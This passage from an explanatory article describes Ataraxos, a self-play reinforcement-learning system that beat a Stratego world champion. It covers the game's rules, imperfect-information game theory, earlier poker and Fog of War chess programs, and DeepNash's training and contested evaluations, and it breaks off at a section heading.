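# Ataraxos, the AI system that beat human experts at Stratego

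## What is Stratego, and what was announced?

Ataraxos is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that plays Stratego, a two-player board wargame in which neither player can see what the other's pieces are. In July 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues reported in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (2025) that Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. When Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, presented its own Stratego system, DeepNash, it noted that programs had long struggled to get beyond amateur level (DeepMind, 2022). Even DeepNash stayed behind the best human players. A team from four American universities built Ataraxos and trained it for less than $8,000. The team's paper appeared in the journal *Nature* on 30 September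 2026.

### The game

Stratego grew out of *L'Attaque*, a game that Hermance Edan patented in France in 1909. The Dutchman Jacques Johan Mogendorff gave Stratego roughly its present form before 1942, and it went on sale in the United States in 1961. Serious players now compete at a yearly world championship and on Strategus, the main website for competitive play.

The board has 10 rows of 10 squares. Two lakes in the middle each cover a block of four squares that no piece may enter or jump over, which leaves 92 playable squares. Each player begins by arranging 40 pieces on the four rows nearest them, with the markings turned away from the opponent. This secret arrangement is called the player's setup. The two rows between the armies start empty, and the lakes divide them into three corridors, each two squares wide.

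The players then take turns moving one piece, normally by one square forwards, backwards or sideways, onto a square that is empty or holds an enemy piece. Moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle. Both players reveal their piece's type, and the higher rank wins. The losing piece leaves the board, or both do if their ranks are equal.

| Piece | Rank | Number per side | Movement | Exception in battle |
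|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshal | 10 | 1 | One square | Loses to the Spy when the Spy attacks |
| General | 9 | 1 | One square | None |
| Colonel | 8 | 2 | One square | None |
| Major | 7 | 3 | One square | None |
| Captain | 6 | 4 | One square | None |
| Lieutenant | 5 | 4 | One square | None |
| Sergeant | 4 | 4 | One square | None |
| Miner | 3 | 5 | One square | Defeats Bombs |
| Scout | 2 | 8 | Any distance in a straight line | None |
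| Spy | 1 | 1 | One square | Defeats the Marshal when attacking |
| Bomb | None | 6 | Cannot move | Defeats every attacker except a Miner |
| Flag | None | 1 | Cannot move | Loses to every attacker |

(Older American sets number the ranks the other way round, with the Marshal as 1.)

Much of the game's strategy comes from the exceptions in the last column. The Marshal outranks every other piece, but the Spy, the weakest piece that can move, captures it if the Spy attacks first. If the Marshal attacks, the Spy loses. Once a battle has revealed a Marshal, its owner therefore has reason to fear any unidentified piece that comes near it. Bombs destroy any piece that attacks them except Miners, which clear them away. Players often surround the Flag with Bombs, and an opponent who has lost all five Miners cannot break through. Scouts are weak, but they can travel the length of an open column to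 attack a piece at the far end. The Scout will often lose the battle, but its owner learns what the other piece is.

Much of Stratego consists of trading pieces for information about the opponent's pieces. Suppose that Red attacks an unknown blue piece with a Captain and meets a Major. Red loses the Captain but now knows where the Major is and can send a Colonel after it. Players also learn from how pieces move. A piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, and a piece that has moved three squares in one turn must be a Scout. Players can also use movement to bluff. If a Sergeant advances straight at an enemy Colonel, the Colonel's owner may take it for a General.

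Game theorists call this imperfect information, meaning that one player may know things that another does not. Chess and Go are games of perfect information because both players can see the whole position. Stratego has no dice or shuffled cards, so a player's uncertainty comes entirely from what the opponent chooses to do and hide.

A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag or by leaving the opponent without a legal move, usually because the opponent has no movable pieces left. The game is a draw if neither player has a legal move.

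Competitive play adds rules against stalling. Under the two-square rule, a piece may not cross the boundary between the same two squares on more than three of its owner's turns in a row. Under the continuous-chasing rule, a player who keeps moving next to enemy pieces that keep moving away may not make a threat that brings back an earlier position from the chase, unless the threat returns the piece to the square it stood on before the player's previous turn. Strategus also has a 200-move rule, which ends the game in a draw after 200 consecutive moves without a battle. It matters most in endings where both Flags are behind Bombs, neither side has a Miner left, and the remaining pieces can avoid one another.

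Niemeijer played his games on Strategus, so all these rules and the site's usual clock applied. Each player started with 15 minutes in reserve, which ran down only after the first 3 seconds of each move.

### Who built Ataraxos, and when

Ataraxos finished training more than 15 months before MIT's announcement in the autumn of 2026. The team launched the final training run at the end of May 2025, and it took a little under two weeks. Niemeijer played his 20 games over three weeks in July, and all of them are available in the team's online archive, AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. From 1 to 3 August, people attending the world championship could play against the system themselves. The first preprint, a paper that researchers put online ahead of journal publication, followed in November 2025. *Nature* published its version on 30 September 2026, and MIT announced it the same day. In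 October the team posted a revised and much longer preprint under a new title, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, with experiments in three further games.

MIT's news office announced Ataraxos in Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026), which said that the system beat top-ranked players by a large margin, cost far less to train than the next best programs, and might one day help people with negotiations, cybersecurity or military decisions. Zewe overstated the results by writing that the system also outperformed top human players in other games with different rules and designs. The only other game in which Sokota and colleagues report matches against people is Barrage Stratego, a quicker variant of the same game. In the two card games they tried, Hanabi and *dou dizhu*, they compared Ataraxos with earlier programs.

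Calling the team "MIT researchers" is convenient but not very accurate, because several members work elsewhere. The lead author, Samuel Sokota, is at Carnegie Mellon University, and the senior author, Gabriele Farina, is at MIT. They conceived the project with J. Zico Kolter, also of Carnegie Mellon, and the two of them supervised it and wrote the first draft of the paper. Eugene Vinitsky is at New York University, Hengyuan Hu is at Stanford, and Zhiyuan Fan, who joined the author list after the first preprint, is at MIT. The MIT announcement wrongly describes Kolter and Vinitsky as graduate students at New York University. The paper places Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and lists startup funding for Vinitsky from a New York University department, which universities normally give to new professors. The project's funders included the US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation.

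### How a program learns such a game

A Stratego program has to choose a setup and then, in a game of typical length, make nearly 200 moves. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible choice in each situation. For example, if an unidentified blue piece has just moved next to a red Colonel, Red's policy might be to attack it with probability 0.3, retreat with probability 0.5, and move a different piece with probability 0.2. A policy for setups works the same way, but the choices are which piece to put on which square.

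Nobody could write down such probabilities for every position in Stratego, so the program computes them with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The network takes in a numerical description of what one player can see and remember: that player's own pieces, the squares that enemy pieces occupy, which of those pieces have moved, and what past battles revealed. It then produces a probability for every legal move. Before training, the parameters are arbitrary and the moves make little sense. The network uses the same parameters for all positions, so a change that improves play in one position tends to alter play in similar ones too. This is how it can handle positions that did not come up in training.

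Reinforcement learning sets the parameters by trial and error. The program plays a game and receives a score at the end, which for Ataraxos is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make choices that turned out better than expected more likely, and those that turned out worse less likely. If the network attacks an unknown piece with its General, hits a Bomb and goes on to lose, it becomes slightly less likely to make that attack next time. A single game is poor evidence, since the same attack might have captured a Captain, but the luck averages out over millions of games.

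In self-play, the program plays those games against itself. One network plays both Red and Blue, each time seeing only what that side is allowed to see, and learns from the results. Ataraxos learned entirely through self-play, from a random start and without any human games. Self-play is useful because the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. Its weakness is that a program that has only played itself may be unprepared for people who play differently.

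The finished system has three parts: policy networks that choose the setup and propose moves, a belief network that estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces, and a search that does extra computation before each move to improve on the proposed move.

Two measures of playing strength come up constantly in work on Stratego. The effective win rate is the share of games won, with each draw counting as half a win. Against Niemeijer, Ataraxos had 15 wins and 4 draws in 20 games, so its effective win rate was (15 + 2) / 20, or 85 percent. The other measure is Elo, a rating scale that chess players have used for decades. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. On the usual version of the scale, a player rated D points above an opponent should have an effective win rate of

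1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Under Elo, a player's expected score is 50 percent against an equally rated opponent, 64 percent with a 100-point lead, and 76 percent with a 200-point lead. Developers can use Elo to track a program's progress during training by testing each new version against a fixed opponent and converting the results into ratings.

Sokota and colleagues call Elo useful but flawed for Stratego. The formula assumes that rating gaps add up. If Anna scores 64 percent against Ben, and Ben scores 64 percent against Carla, each gap is 100 points, so Anna should be 200 points above Carla and score 76 percent against her. In Stratego her actual score may well be lower, because good players randomize a great deal, which can narrow the margins between them. A gap in Elo points is therefore only a rough guide to results in Stratego.

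Randomizing matters because an opponent who can predict a player's choices can work out what that player is hiding. A toy version of the game illustrates this. Red must hide the Flag in one of two corners, and Blue can make only one attack, on one corner. An attack on the wrong corner fails. If the Flag is in the left corner, which is weak, an attack there always succeeds. The right corner is easier to defend, so an attack on a Flag there succeeds only half the time.

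The right corner is safer for Red, but if Red always hides the Flag there, Blue will always attack there and win half the games. Suppose Red puts the Flag on the left with probability p. An attack on the left then succeeds with probability p, and an attack on the right with probability (1 − p)/2. These are equal when p is one third, and Blue then wins one game in three whichever corner it attacks. The same calculation for Blue shows that it should attack on the left one time in three. If it attacks on the right more than two times in three, Red can do better by hiding the Flag on the left.

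This pair of policies is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing policy alone. Red uses the worse corner in a third of games, which would look like a blunder to someone who watched only one of those games. Even if Red announced the probabilities in advance, Blue would win no more than a third of the games on average. The same kind of guarantee holds in any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In full Stratego both sides have the same pieces, so a player who followed an equilibrium policy and played each color equally often would at least break even, on average, against any opponent. Nobody has worked out such a policy for Stratego, which is far too large for this kind of arithmetic.

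## Why is hidden information hard for game-playing programs?

A chess program chooses a move by searching ahead from the current position. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on for as many turns as time allows. It then scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Go programs do the same thing more selectively. The method works because a position in either game has a single value, however the players reached it, so the program can ignore positions that the game could have reached but did not.

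Suppose that in Stratego, Red moves an unidentified Sergeant next to a blue Colonel. The move is good for Red if Blue retreats and bad if Blue attacks. Blue cannot see that the piece is a Sergeant, so Blue has to consider how often Red would make this move with the General or the Marshal rather than a weaker piece. Blue should retreat if Red mostly does it with strong pieces, but attack if Red does it with any piece. The value of moving the Sergeant therefore depends on what Red would have done with the General, even if Red's General is on the other side of the board. Sokota and colleagues add that it also depends on earlier moves, since these affect what Blue has reason to believe.

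### A small bluffing game

A much smaller game shows the problem in numbers. Red has one piece, which is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only Red knows which. Red can hold the piece back or advance it. If Red advances, Blue must flee or fight. The table gives Red's score, and Blue loses whatever Red gains.

| Red's piece | Red holds back | Red advances, Blue flees | Red advances, Blue stands |
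|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Weak | 0 | 1 | −2 |

A strong piece should always advance, because it gains at least 1 by doing so. It is harder to choose the probability, b, of advancing a weak piece. Blue stands with probability s.

Blue sees a piece advance and does not know which kind it is. Strong pieces always advance and weak ones do so with probability b, so the chance that this one is weak is b/(1 + b). Fleeing costs Blue 1. Standing costs 2 against a strong piece and wins 2 against a weak one, so its average cost is

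(2 − 2b) / (1 + b).

This equals 1 when b is 1/3. Blue should always flee if Red bluffs less often than that, and always stand if Red bluffs more often.

If Red bluffs by advancing a weak piece, it gains 1 when Blue flees and loses 2 when Blue stands. If Blue stands with probability s, the bluff is worth (1 − s) − 2s = 1 − 3s on average. Holding back is worth 0, so the two options are equal when s is 1/3. In equilibrium, Blue stands against one advance in three, and Red advances one time in three when its piece is weak. A strong piece earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3 on average, and a weak piece earns 0. Since the two are equally likely, the game is worth 2/3 to Red.

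Suppose instead that Red always advances the weak piece. Half of all advancing pieces are now weak, so Blue breaks even on average by standing but still loses 1 by fleeing. Blue should therefore always stand. Each bluff then loses 2, which cancels what the strong piece wins, and Red's average falls to 0. If Red never bluffs, Blue flees from every advance and Red averages 1/2, the same as if the piece lay face up. Hiding the piece gains Red an extra 1/6 on average, but only if Red bluffs at the right rate.

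A search for the best move cannot find that rate. When Blue stands one time in three, bluffing and holding back both earn the weak piece 0, so a program comparing them would find a tie and could not work out from it that the piece should bluff one time in three. If each side instead keeps switching to its best reply to the other, their choices cycle. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows the same problem in a version of rock-paper-scissors where any round involving scissors counts double. The best policy is to play rock and paper 40 percent of the time each and scissors 20 percent, but against an opponent who does this, all three choices are worth zero.

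A program also cannot study one part of such a game separately from the rest. Suppose that Red now loses 1/2 by holding back a weak piece, perhaps because the piece is in danger where it is. Blue still has the same decision to make, with the same possible wins and losses. But Red now has more reason to bluff, and to keep Red from bluffing every time, Blue must make a bluff worth −1/2. Setting 1 − 3s equal to −1/2 gives s = 1/2, so Blue has to stand half the time instead of a third. Brown and Sandholm (2017) give a similar example, called Coin Toss, in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. One player sees how a coin has landed and may either sell it or let the other player guess. Swapping the sale values of heads and tails changes how often the guesser should say heads from 25 percent to 75 percent, even though the guesser acts only if the coin is not sold.

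### How the poker programs coped

Researchers first overcame this problem in two-player Texas hold'em poker with no limit on bet size. Each player gets two private cards from a deck of 52, so there are 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible hands. Both players see everything else, including the betting and the shared cards.

The solution was to expand the position to include a probability for every private hand that each player might hold, alongside what both players can see. Game theorists call this combination a public belief state. In the bluffing game, if Red bluffs at the equilibrium rate, the state after an advance consists of the advance and the probabilities that Red's hand is strong (3/4) or weak (1/4). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that without such probabilities, the position has no well-defined value for a network to learn.

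Brown and colleagues describe the change with an imaginary referee. Each player receives one card from a deck of 52 but cannot look at it. On every turn, the player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee, who can see the card, picks an action using those probabilities. Both players can then work out how likely each player is to hold each card. Neither player knows anything the other doesn't, so a program can search this game much as it would search chess. But the states and turns are unwieldy, because it takes 104 probabilities to describe the players' beliefs and 156 to describe a single turn. ReBeL, the program that Brown and colleagues built at Facebook, trained neural networks through self-play to evaluate such states. It beat Dong Kim, a leading specialist in two-player poker, over 7,500 hands.

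A further difficulty is that real opponents don't announce their policies. Suppose Blue's program assumes that Red bluffs one time in three. Blue would then lose the same amount on average by standing or fleeing, so the program might settle on always fleeing. Red could respond by advancing every piece and winning 1 per game instead of 2/3. Always standing is just as bad for Blue, because Red would advance only strong pieces and win 2 in half the games.

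Libratus, another poker program, used a remedy Brown and Sandholm had helped to develop. It started with a rough policy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and computed a more detailed policy for each later part of the game it reached. In that computation, the opponent can either play on against the new policy or take what their hand could have earned against the blueprint. Suppose that Blue's blueprint is to stand one time in three. A strong red piece can then take a payoff of 4/3 instead of playing on, and a weak one can take 0. Strong pieces gain by playing on if the new policy has Blue stand more often than that, and weak pieces gain if it has Blue stand less often. Red has nothing to gain only if Blue still stands one time in three. Brown and Sandholm reported in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus defeated four top professionals over 120,000 hands.

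*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a poker program that worked out its policy afresh before each action instead of storing a blueprint. Between actions, it kept only two lists. One gave the probability of each hand DeepStack might hold, judging only from its own actions, and the other gave a value for each hand the opponent might hold. The program looked a few actions ahead, used a neural network to estimate what every hand would be worth from there, and considered only a few bet sizes. These shortcuts reduced the calculation from some 10^160 decision points to about 10^7, which one graphics card could handle in under five seconds. DeepStack beat professionals in a study of 44,000 hands.

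A program must consider hands that it knows it does not have. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) explains why, using the example of a player who holds two kings. If the search covers only situations in which the player has those kings, the simulated opponent will respond as though it had seen them. In the bluffing game, if the search covered only the weak piece, Blue would stand every time and Red would never bluff.

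The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of possible hands. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* that these methods divide their computing time among all the situations that the public information allows. With 1,326 hands, each can still get a useful share. In a game with no public information, searching from the current position would mean solving the entire game. Brown and colleagues said ReBeL's main limitation is that the input to its networks grows in proportion to the number of private possibilities.

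### From 1,326 hands to 10^33 setups

In Stratego the equivalent of a private hand is a setup. Forty distinct pieces could fill the 40 starting squares in 40! ways, where 40! means 40 × 39 × 38 and so on down to 1. But exchanging two Scouts changes nothing, so the count must be divided by 8! for the Scouts, and likewise for the six Bombs, the five Miners, the four each of Captains, Lieutenants and Sergeants, the three Majors and the two Colonels. The number of different setups is

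40! / (8! · 6! · 5! · 4! · 4! · 4! · 3! · 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10^33.

That is about 10^30 times the number of hands in Texas hold'em. A computer that listed a billion setups every second would need about 45 million billion years to list them all, and a poker-style search would have to do far more than list them. The DeepNash paper, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022), gives a much larger figure of 10^66 possible deployments for each player, but that is the number of ways to combine both players' setups. The corresponding figure for Texas hold'em is about 1.6 million pairs of hands.

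The possibilities shrink as battles reveal pieces and movement rules out Bombs and the Flag, but a huge number can remain even after heavy losses. Suppose Blue has lost half its army and its 20 remaining pieces, all hidden, are the Flag, six Bombs, four Scouts, three Miners, two Sergeants, a Colonel, the General, the Marshal and the Spy. Before Red takes account of which pieces have moved, they could be arranged in about 12 trillion ways.

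Stratego also lets players choose their starting setups, whereas a fair shuffle in poker makes every hand equally likely at first. Some setups are far more sensible than others, so a program cannot assign probabilities to them without some idea of how its opponent likes to arrange pieces.

Other games have hidden information on a similar scale. Legends of Code and Magic, a digital card game made for AI competitions, has about 2^101 (2.5 × 10^30) possible hidden states when its battle phase begins. According to *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), this is too many for the methods behind DeepStack and ReBeL to handle.

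### The length of the game

Stratego games are also long. Perolat and colleagues note that a win often takes hundreds of moves and that it is hard to link any one action to the result. If Red reveals the position of its General on move 30 and loses on move 350, a program cannot tell from the result alone whether revealing the General contributed to the loss. Games between copies of a program can be even longer. Ataraxos played 208 billion moves in 163 million finished training games, or nearly 1,300 per game, counting both sides.

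Long games make the other difficulties worse. A search cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it has to stop early and estimate the value of the positions it has reached. Those values depend on what each player believes about the other's pieces, and those beliefs depend on how both would have played every earlier move with every possible setup. Perolat and colleagues put the number of possible states in Stratego's game tree at 10^535, compared with 10^360 for Go and 10^164 for no-limit Texas hold'em. Chess-style search works in Go but fails in poker, even though Go's tree is much larger, because size matters less than whether a program can break the game into parts. Stratego has the largest tree of the three and is also hard to break up.

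### Searching without listing every possibility

Some researchers have tried to keep search but drop the requirement to consider every possibility. The clearest success is Obscuro, a Fog of War chess program presented in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025). In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king.

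Zhang and Sandholm wanted to avoid working with common knowledge, meaning what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on without end. Suppose Red has narrowed the true position down to a set of possibilities. For each position in the set, Blue would consider other positions possible, and for each of those, Red would consider still others. Older methods follow this chain until it adds nothing new. In Texas hold'em, they end up with at most 1.6 million combinations of hands. In Fog of War chess, a player's own set often contains a million positions, and the full chain can reach 10^18. Zhang and Sandholm give an example of two positions that have little in common but are connected by nine steps of "I think that you think".

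Obscuro cuts the chain short by dropping a position from its search if Red knows that Blue knows that Red has ruled it out. It keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen. On each move, it picks at most a few hundred of these at random and adds them to the calculations saved from its previous move. It then computes an approximate equilibrium for the positions that remain, extends the most relevant lines of play, and repeats both steps until its time runs out. Obscuro can bluff because its search includes positions that Blue might still think possible, even when Red knows they are false.

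Obscuro beat the top-ranked player on chess.com as of August 2024, who was rated 2318, by 16 games to 4 over two days. It also won 97 of 100 games against players rated between 1450 and 2006, and scored 85 percent over 1,000 games against the best earlier program, which Zhang and Sandholm had also built. It played all these games on ordinary consumer hardware.

In theory, the shortcut can make a good policy easier to exploit, as Zhang and Sandholm prove for the earlier version of their method in *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021). Suppose Red sees a random number, then both players choose heads or tails, and Blue wins if they match. Red's blueprint is to choose heads slightly too often, whatever the number. When the number is 7, the search treats Red's policy for all the other numbers as fixed and makes up for the imbalance by choosing tails. But it would make the same correction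 for any number, so Red always chooses tails, and Blue can win every time by choosing tails too. In their experiments on medium-sized games, though, the method always made play harder to exploit. Obscuro's version is more flexible, but it also lacks a full guarantee.

Obscuro's approach would not transfer directly to Stratego. The program stores every possible position in memory, which is infeasible with 10^33 setups, and it gets its estimates of who is winning from Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine. When Zhang and Sandholm replaced those estimates with a simple formula, the full version scored 82 percent against the weakened one. For more complex games, they suggest using reinforcement learning to produce the estimates and a model of the opponent to choose which positions to consider. Ataraxos does both, using a belief network as its model of the opponent.

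More recent work takes other approaches. Kubíček and Lisý trained a program to group similar private situations, so that a search has to consider only a small, fixed number of groups. It won up to 80 percent of games against players trained without search, including in games where some decisions involved more than 10^18 possible states. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) instead lets a program continue its reinforcement learning during the game. In Battleship, the program won over 80 percent of games against an opponent that did no extra learning.

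Only one of these methods, the earlier version of Zhang and Sandholm's, existed when DeepMind presented DeepNash in 2022. Perolat and colleagues concluded that no search technique available at the time could handle Stratego, and designed DeepNash to play without search.

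## How good were earlier Stratego programs?

Before DeepNash, Stratego programs followed hand-written rules and played weakly. Robert (2023), in *Conception of an AI for the game Stratego*, judged that most were only slightly above amateur level. Games researchers building their own program wrote on Maastricht University's *Stratego* page that people could often beat such programs easily because of bluffing.

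### Programs written by hand

The simplest programs scored each legal move on its own, using fixed numbers for risks and rewards, and played the move with the highest score. Several such programs entered a 2012 contest held by the University Computer Club in Australia. The contest software, the Stratego Evaluator, lasted beyond the event, and both DeepNash and Ataraxos later played against some of the entrants.

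Robert rewrote two of these programs, Asmodeus and Hunter, and watched them play. Asmodeus headed for the best enemy piece to attack but ignored threats along the way, so it sometimes lost its own pieces. Hunter took threats into account, but it sometimes kept retreating even when it was ahead, and the game ended in a draw. Peternlewis, which won the contest, had a more sensible plan. It sent out its low-ranking pieces first to identify the enemy's, used that information to win material, and finally sent its Miners against pieces that had never moved.

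Asmodeus and Hunter also always made the same move in the same position, so an opponent who had worked out their scoring could predict their moves.

Other programmers borrowed search methods from chess, but Schoenmakers (2021), in *AI for Stratego*, reported that their programs had done poorly because of the hidden information. One of the better attempts was Demon of Ignorance, an open-source program that combines chess-style search with estimates of what the hidden pieces are. If it reaches its usual search limit in the middle of a series of captures, it keeps searching until the captures end. Robert, who played against it, was impressed by how human it seemed. It defended patiently, appeared to follow plans, and sometimes bluffed.

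Stratego programs had a world championship, which ranked them only against each other. Probe won it in 2007, 2008 and 2010, and Master of the Flag won it in 2009.

Vincent de Boer, who wrote a program called Invincible for his 2007 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, knew much better than most programmers what strong play looked like. He became Stratego world champion for the third time that same year. In *Stratego, the art of war*, an article in the university newspaper Delta, he said that chess players have to look as far ahead as they can, whereas the challenge in Stratego is to think backwards, remembering as much of the game as possible and drawing conclusions from it.

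Invincible did some of this with a table of guesses about the rank of each enemy piece, which it updated after every move. A simple version of the calculation assumes that all arrangements of the 40 pieces are equally likely, so any one piece has an 8/40, or 20 percent, chance of being a Scout. Once the piece moves, it cannot be the Flag or one of the six Bombs, so the chance rises to 8/33, or 24 percent.

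De Boer also gave each piece a value. The highest-ranking piece was worth 1, a Bomb was worth 0.5, and the Spy was worth half as much as the Marshal. The Marshal was worth less while the Spy that could capture it was still alive. Information also had value, so losing a Captain to an unknown Major counted as a smaller loss than losing it to a known one, because it revealed the Major. According to Robert, Invincible also worked with plans instead of choosing each move separately, which is closer to how good players think.

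Fixed rules like these handle bluffing poorly, because how readily a program should treat a move as a bluff depends on how often the opponent bluffs.

### How DeepNash learned

De Boer joined DeepMind's researchers as a co-author of the DeepNash paper, but the program learned both how to arrange its pieces and how to move them by playing against itself, without using his table of piece values.

In a game like this, ordinary self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies without settling. In the toy game where Red hides the Flag in the weak left corner or the stronger right one, Red keeps switching to whichever corner Blue has been neglecting, and Blue keeps following.

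DeepMind's remedy was an algorithm called Regularised Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD. "Nash" refers to the mathematician John Nash, after whom game theorists name this kind of equilibrium. "Regularised" means that the algorithm penalizes a policy for moving away from some reference policy. It repeats three steps:

1. Choose a reference policy for each player, and change the scoring so that players pay a penalty for moving away from their reference policies.
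2. Let both players learn under the new scoring until their policies settle.
3. Make the settled policies the new reference policies, and return to the first step.

Suppose that a player's policy makes a certain choice with probability π, and the reference policy makes it with probability ρ. Whenever the player makes that choice, R-NaD subtracts

η × ln(π/ρ)

from the player's score and adds the same amount to the opponent's, so that one side's gain is still the other's loss. The number η sets the strength of the penalty. With η at 0.2, a player who makes a choice 40 percent of the time, when the reference policy makes it 10 percent of the time, pays 0.2 × ln 4, or about 0.28, each time. If the player makes a choice less often than the reference policy does, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. Averaged over all the player's choices, the penalty equals η times the KL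 divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

The penalty stops the circling because it grows as a policy swings further towards one choice. Red can still respond to Blue's habits, but the penalty for a large swing outweighs the gain, so the swings get smaller until the players settle. However, they settle on good policies for the game with penalties rather than the original one. R-NaD therefore needs the third step, which makes the settled policies the new reference policies. The penalty for playing them drops to zero, and the players can move a bit further. If they settle again without having moved, the penalty is no longer affecting their play, and they have reached an equilibrium of the original game.

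The toy game is small enough to work this out exactly. In the table, both players start by choosing a corner with a coin toss, a successful attack is worth 1 point to Blue, and η is 0.2.

| Round | Red hides the Flag on the left | Blue attacks on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 44% |
| 2 | 28% | 35% |
| 3 | 31% | 31% |
| 4 | 34% | 32% |
| 5 | 34% | 33% |
| Equilibrium | 33.3% | 33.3% |

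If training stopped after the first round, Blue would still attack on the left too often. Red could take advantage by always hiding the Flag on the right, cutting Blue's success rate from 33 to 28 percent. By the fifth round, almost nothing is left to exploit.

In Stratego, no one can calculate where the policies will settle, so DeepNash used a neural network to approximate each step. According to Robert, copies of the program played complete games and put them in a queue. A separate part of the system, the learner, took batches of games from the queue and used them to adjust the network. The network's input was a stack of 82 grids, each 10 by 10 like the board. The network had separate outputs for placing the 40 pieces one by one, choosing a piece to move, and choosing where to move it. A fourth output estimated how well the player was doing.

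The learner made 7.21 million updates, on hardware that would have cost millions of dollars to rent. With far fewer resources, Robert ran a reduced version of R-NaD from OpenSpiel, a public software library, on full Stratego for 100,000 updates, about 1.4 percent as many. His program often played random or bad moves. This was hardly a fair test of the algorithm, because the public version was meant for smaller games and Robert could not give it information such as which pieces had already been revealed in battle.

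The approximation also weakens the guarantee. One can easily check in the toy game that neither player can gain by changing policy, but in Stratego the only practical way to look for weaknesses in DeepNash was to have strong opponents play against it.

### Choosing moves without search

DeepNash picked each move at random, weighted by the probabilities from its network. It did no search, so it could not look ahead to check whether a move was a blunder. A network of this kind tends to leave a little probability on bad moves even after long training. If a program makes 200 moves in a game, each with a 1 percent chance of being a serious mistake, it has an 87 percent chance of making at least one.

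Perolat and colleagues therefore corrected the policy by hand. They removed moves with very low probabilities, rounded the remaining probabilities, and added some rules at play time to catch clear mistakes. A good bluff may be worth playing only once in a hundred times, so removing moves based on probability alone removes such bluffs along with the blunders. The team accepted that DeepNash would be slightly more predictable in order to make it more reliable.

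### Forty-two wins on Gravon

DeepMind reported that DeepNash won more than 97 percent of its games against the best existing programs, including several winners of the computer world championship, and often won every game against an opponent. This was a big step forward, but the results could not show how DeepNash compared with the best human players, who also beat those programs. Ataraxos later did about as well against five of the 2012 programs, and Sokota and colleagues concluded that such opponents were useful only as a basic check that a system works.

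The more important test took place in April 2022 on Gravon, a website where people play Stratego and other board games. DeepNash won 42 of the 50 games that Perolat and colleagues counted, or 84 percent. This ranked it in the site's top three, both for 2022 and for all time. DeepMind described DeepNash's opponents as "top expert human players".

Sokota and colleagues dispute that description. They say that most of the Stratego community had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents were far weaker than the best players. They cite the site's rankings and player statistics. The final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 players, so third place that year is weaker evidence of skill than it might seem.

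The all-time ranking is stronger evidence because it also covers the years when Gravon was busier. But ratings depend on results against whoever is playing at the time. DeepNash earned its place in 50 games against the players still on Gravon, without having to face the strongest players from earlier years.

In the DeepNash paper, Perolat and colleagues wrote that the system was competing with human expert players, a more cautious claim than the "mastering" in the title. They did not say that it had beaten the world's best. Its top-three place on Gravon is reasonable support for the cautious claim but much weaker evidence that it had mastered Stratego.

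The other objections concern what the opponents knew. They did not know that their ordinary online games were part of an official evaluation, so Sokota and colleagues suggest that they may not have tried their hardest. They also did not know that they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for the kinds of mistakes that programs make. Nor did they know that its policy was fixed, and that any weakness they found would therefore still be there in the next game. A human opponent might have noticed and adapted.

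DeepNash's opponents on Gravon did not know they were facing a program, so they played as they normally would. This made DeepNash's results easier to compare with those of other players on the site, since some opponents might have spent their games experimenting if they had known. But it also made Gravon a poor test of whether R-NaD had made DeepNash hard to exploit, because that requires opponents who are trying to exploit the program.

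Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, a rival system, so they have an interest in making DeepNash's record look less impressive. But they based their point about the size of the player pool on public rankings, and a later event gave some support to their view of DeepNash's opponents.

### The 2023 world championship

DeepNash played stronger opponents in a demonstration at the 2023 Stratego World Championship. It won 19 games and lost 9, according to Sokota and colleagues, who cite a report on the website Stratego News. They add that it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it faced, including Pim Niemeijer.

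DeepNash won 19 of the 28 games, or 68 percent, down from 84 percent on Gravon. With so few games, the drop could be partly or even entirely luck. DeepNash's record against the leading players matters more. A program as good as they were should have won about half its games against them, and DeepNash won fewer. Its overall result was still good against tournament players, and no hand-written program had come close to it.

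However, DeepNash played only a few games against each of several people, in a demonstration rather than a controlled match, so the results cannot show precisely how far it was behind the best players. A long series against one leading player would have given a clearer answer, as would a match against Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues proposed a match between the two programs, but DeepMind told them that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

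## How does Ataraxos learn by playing itself?

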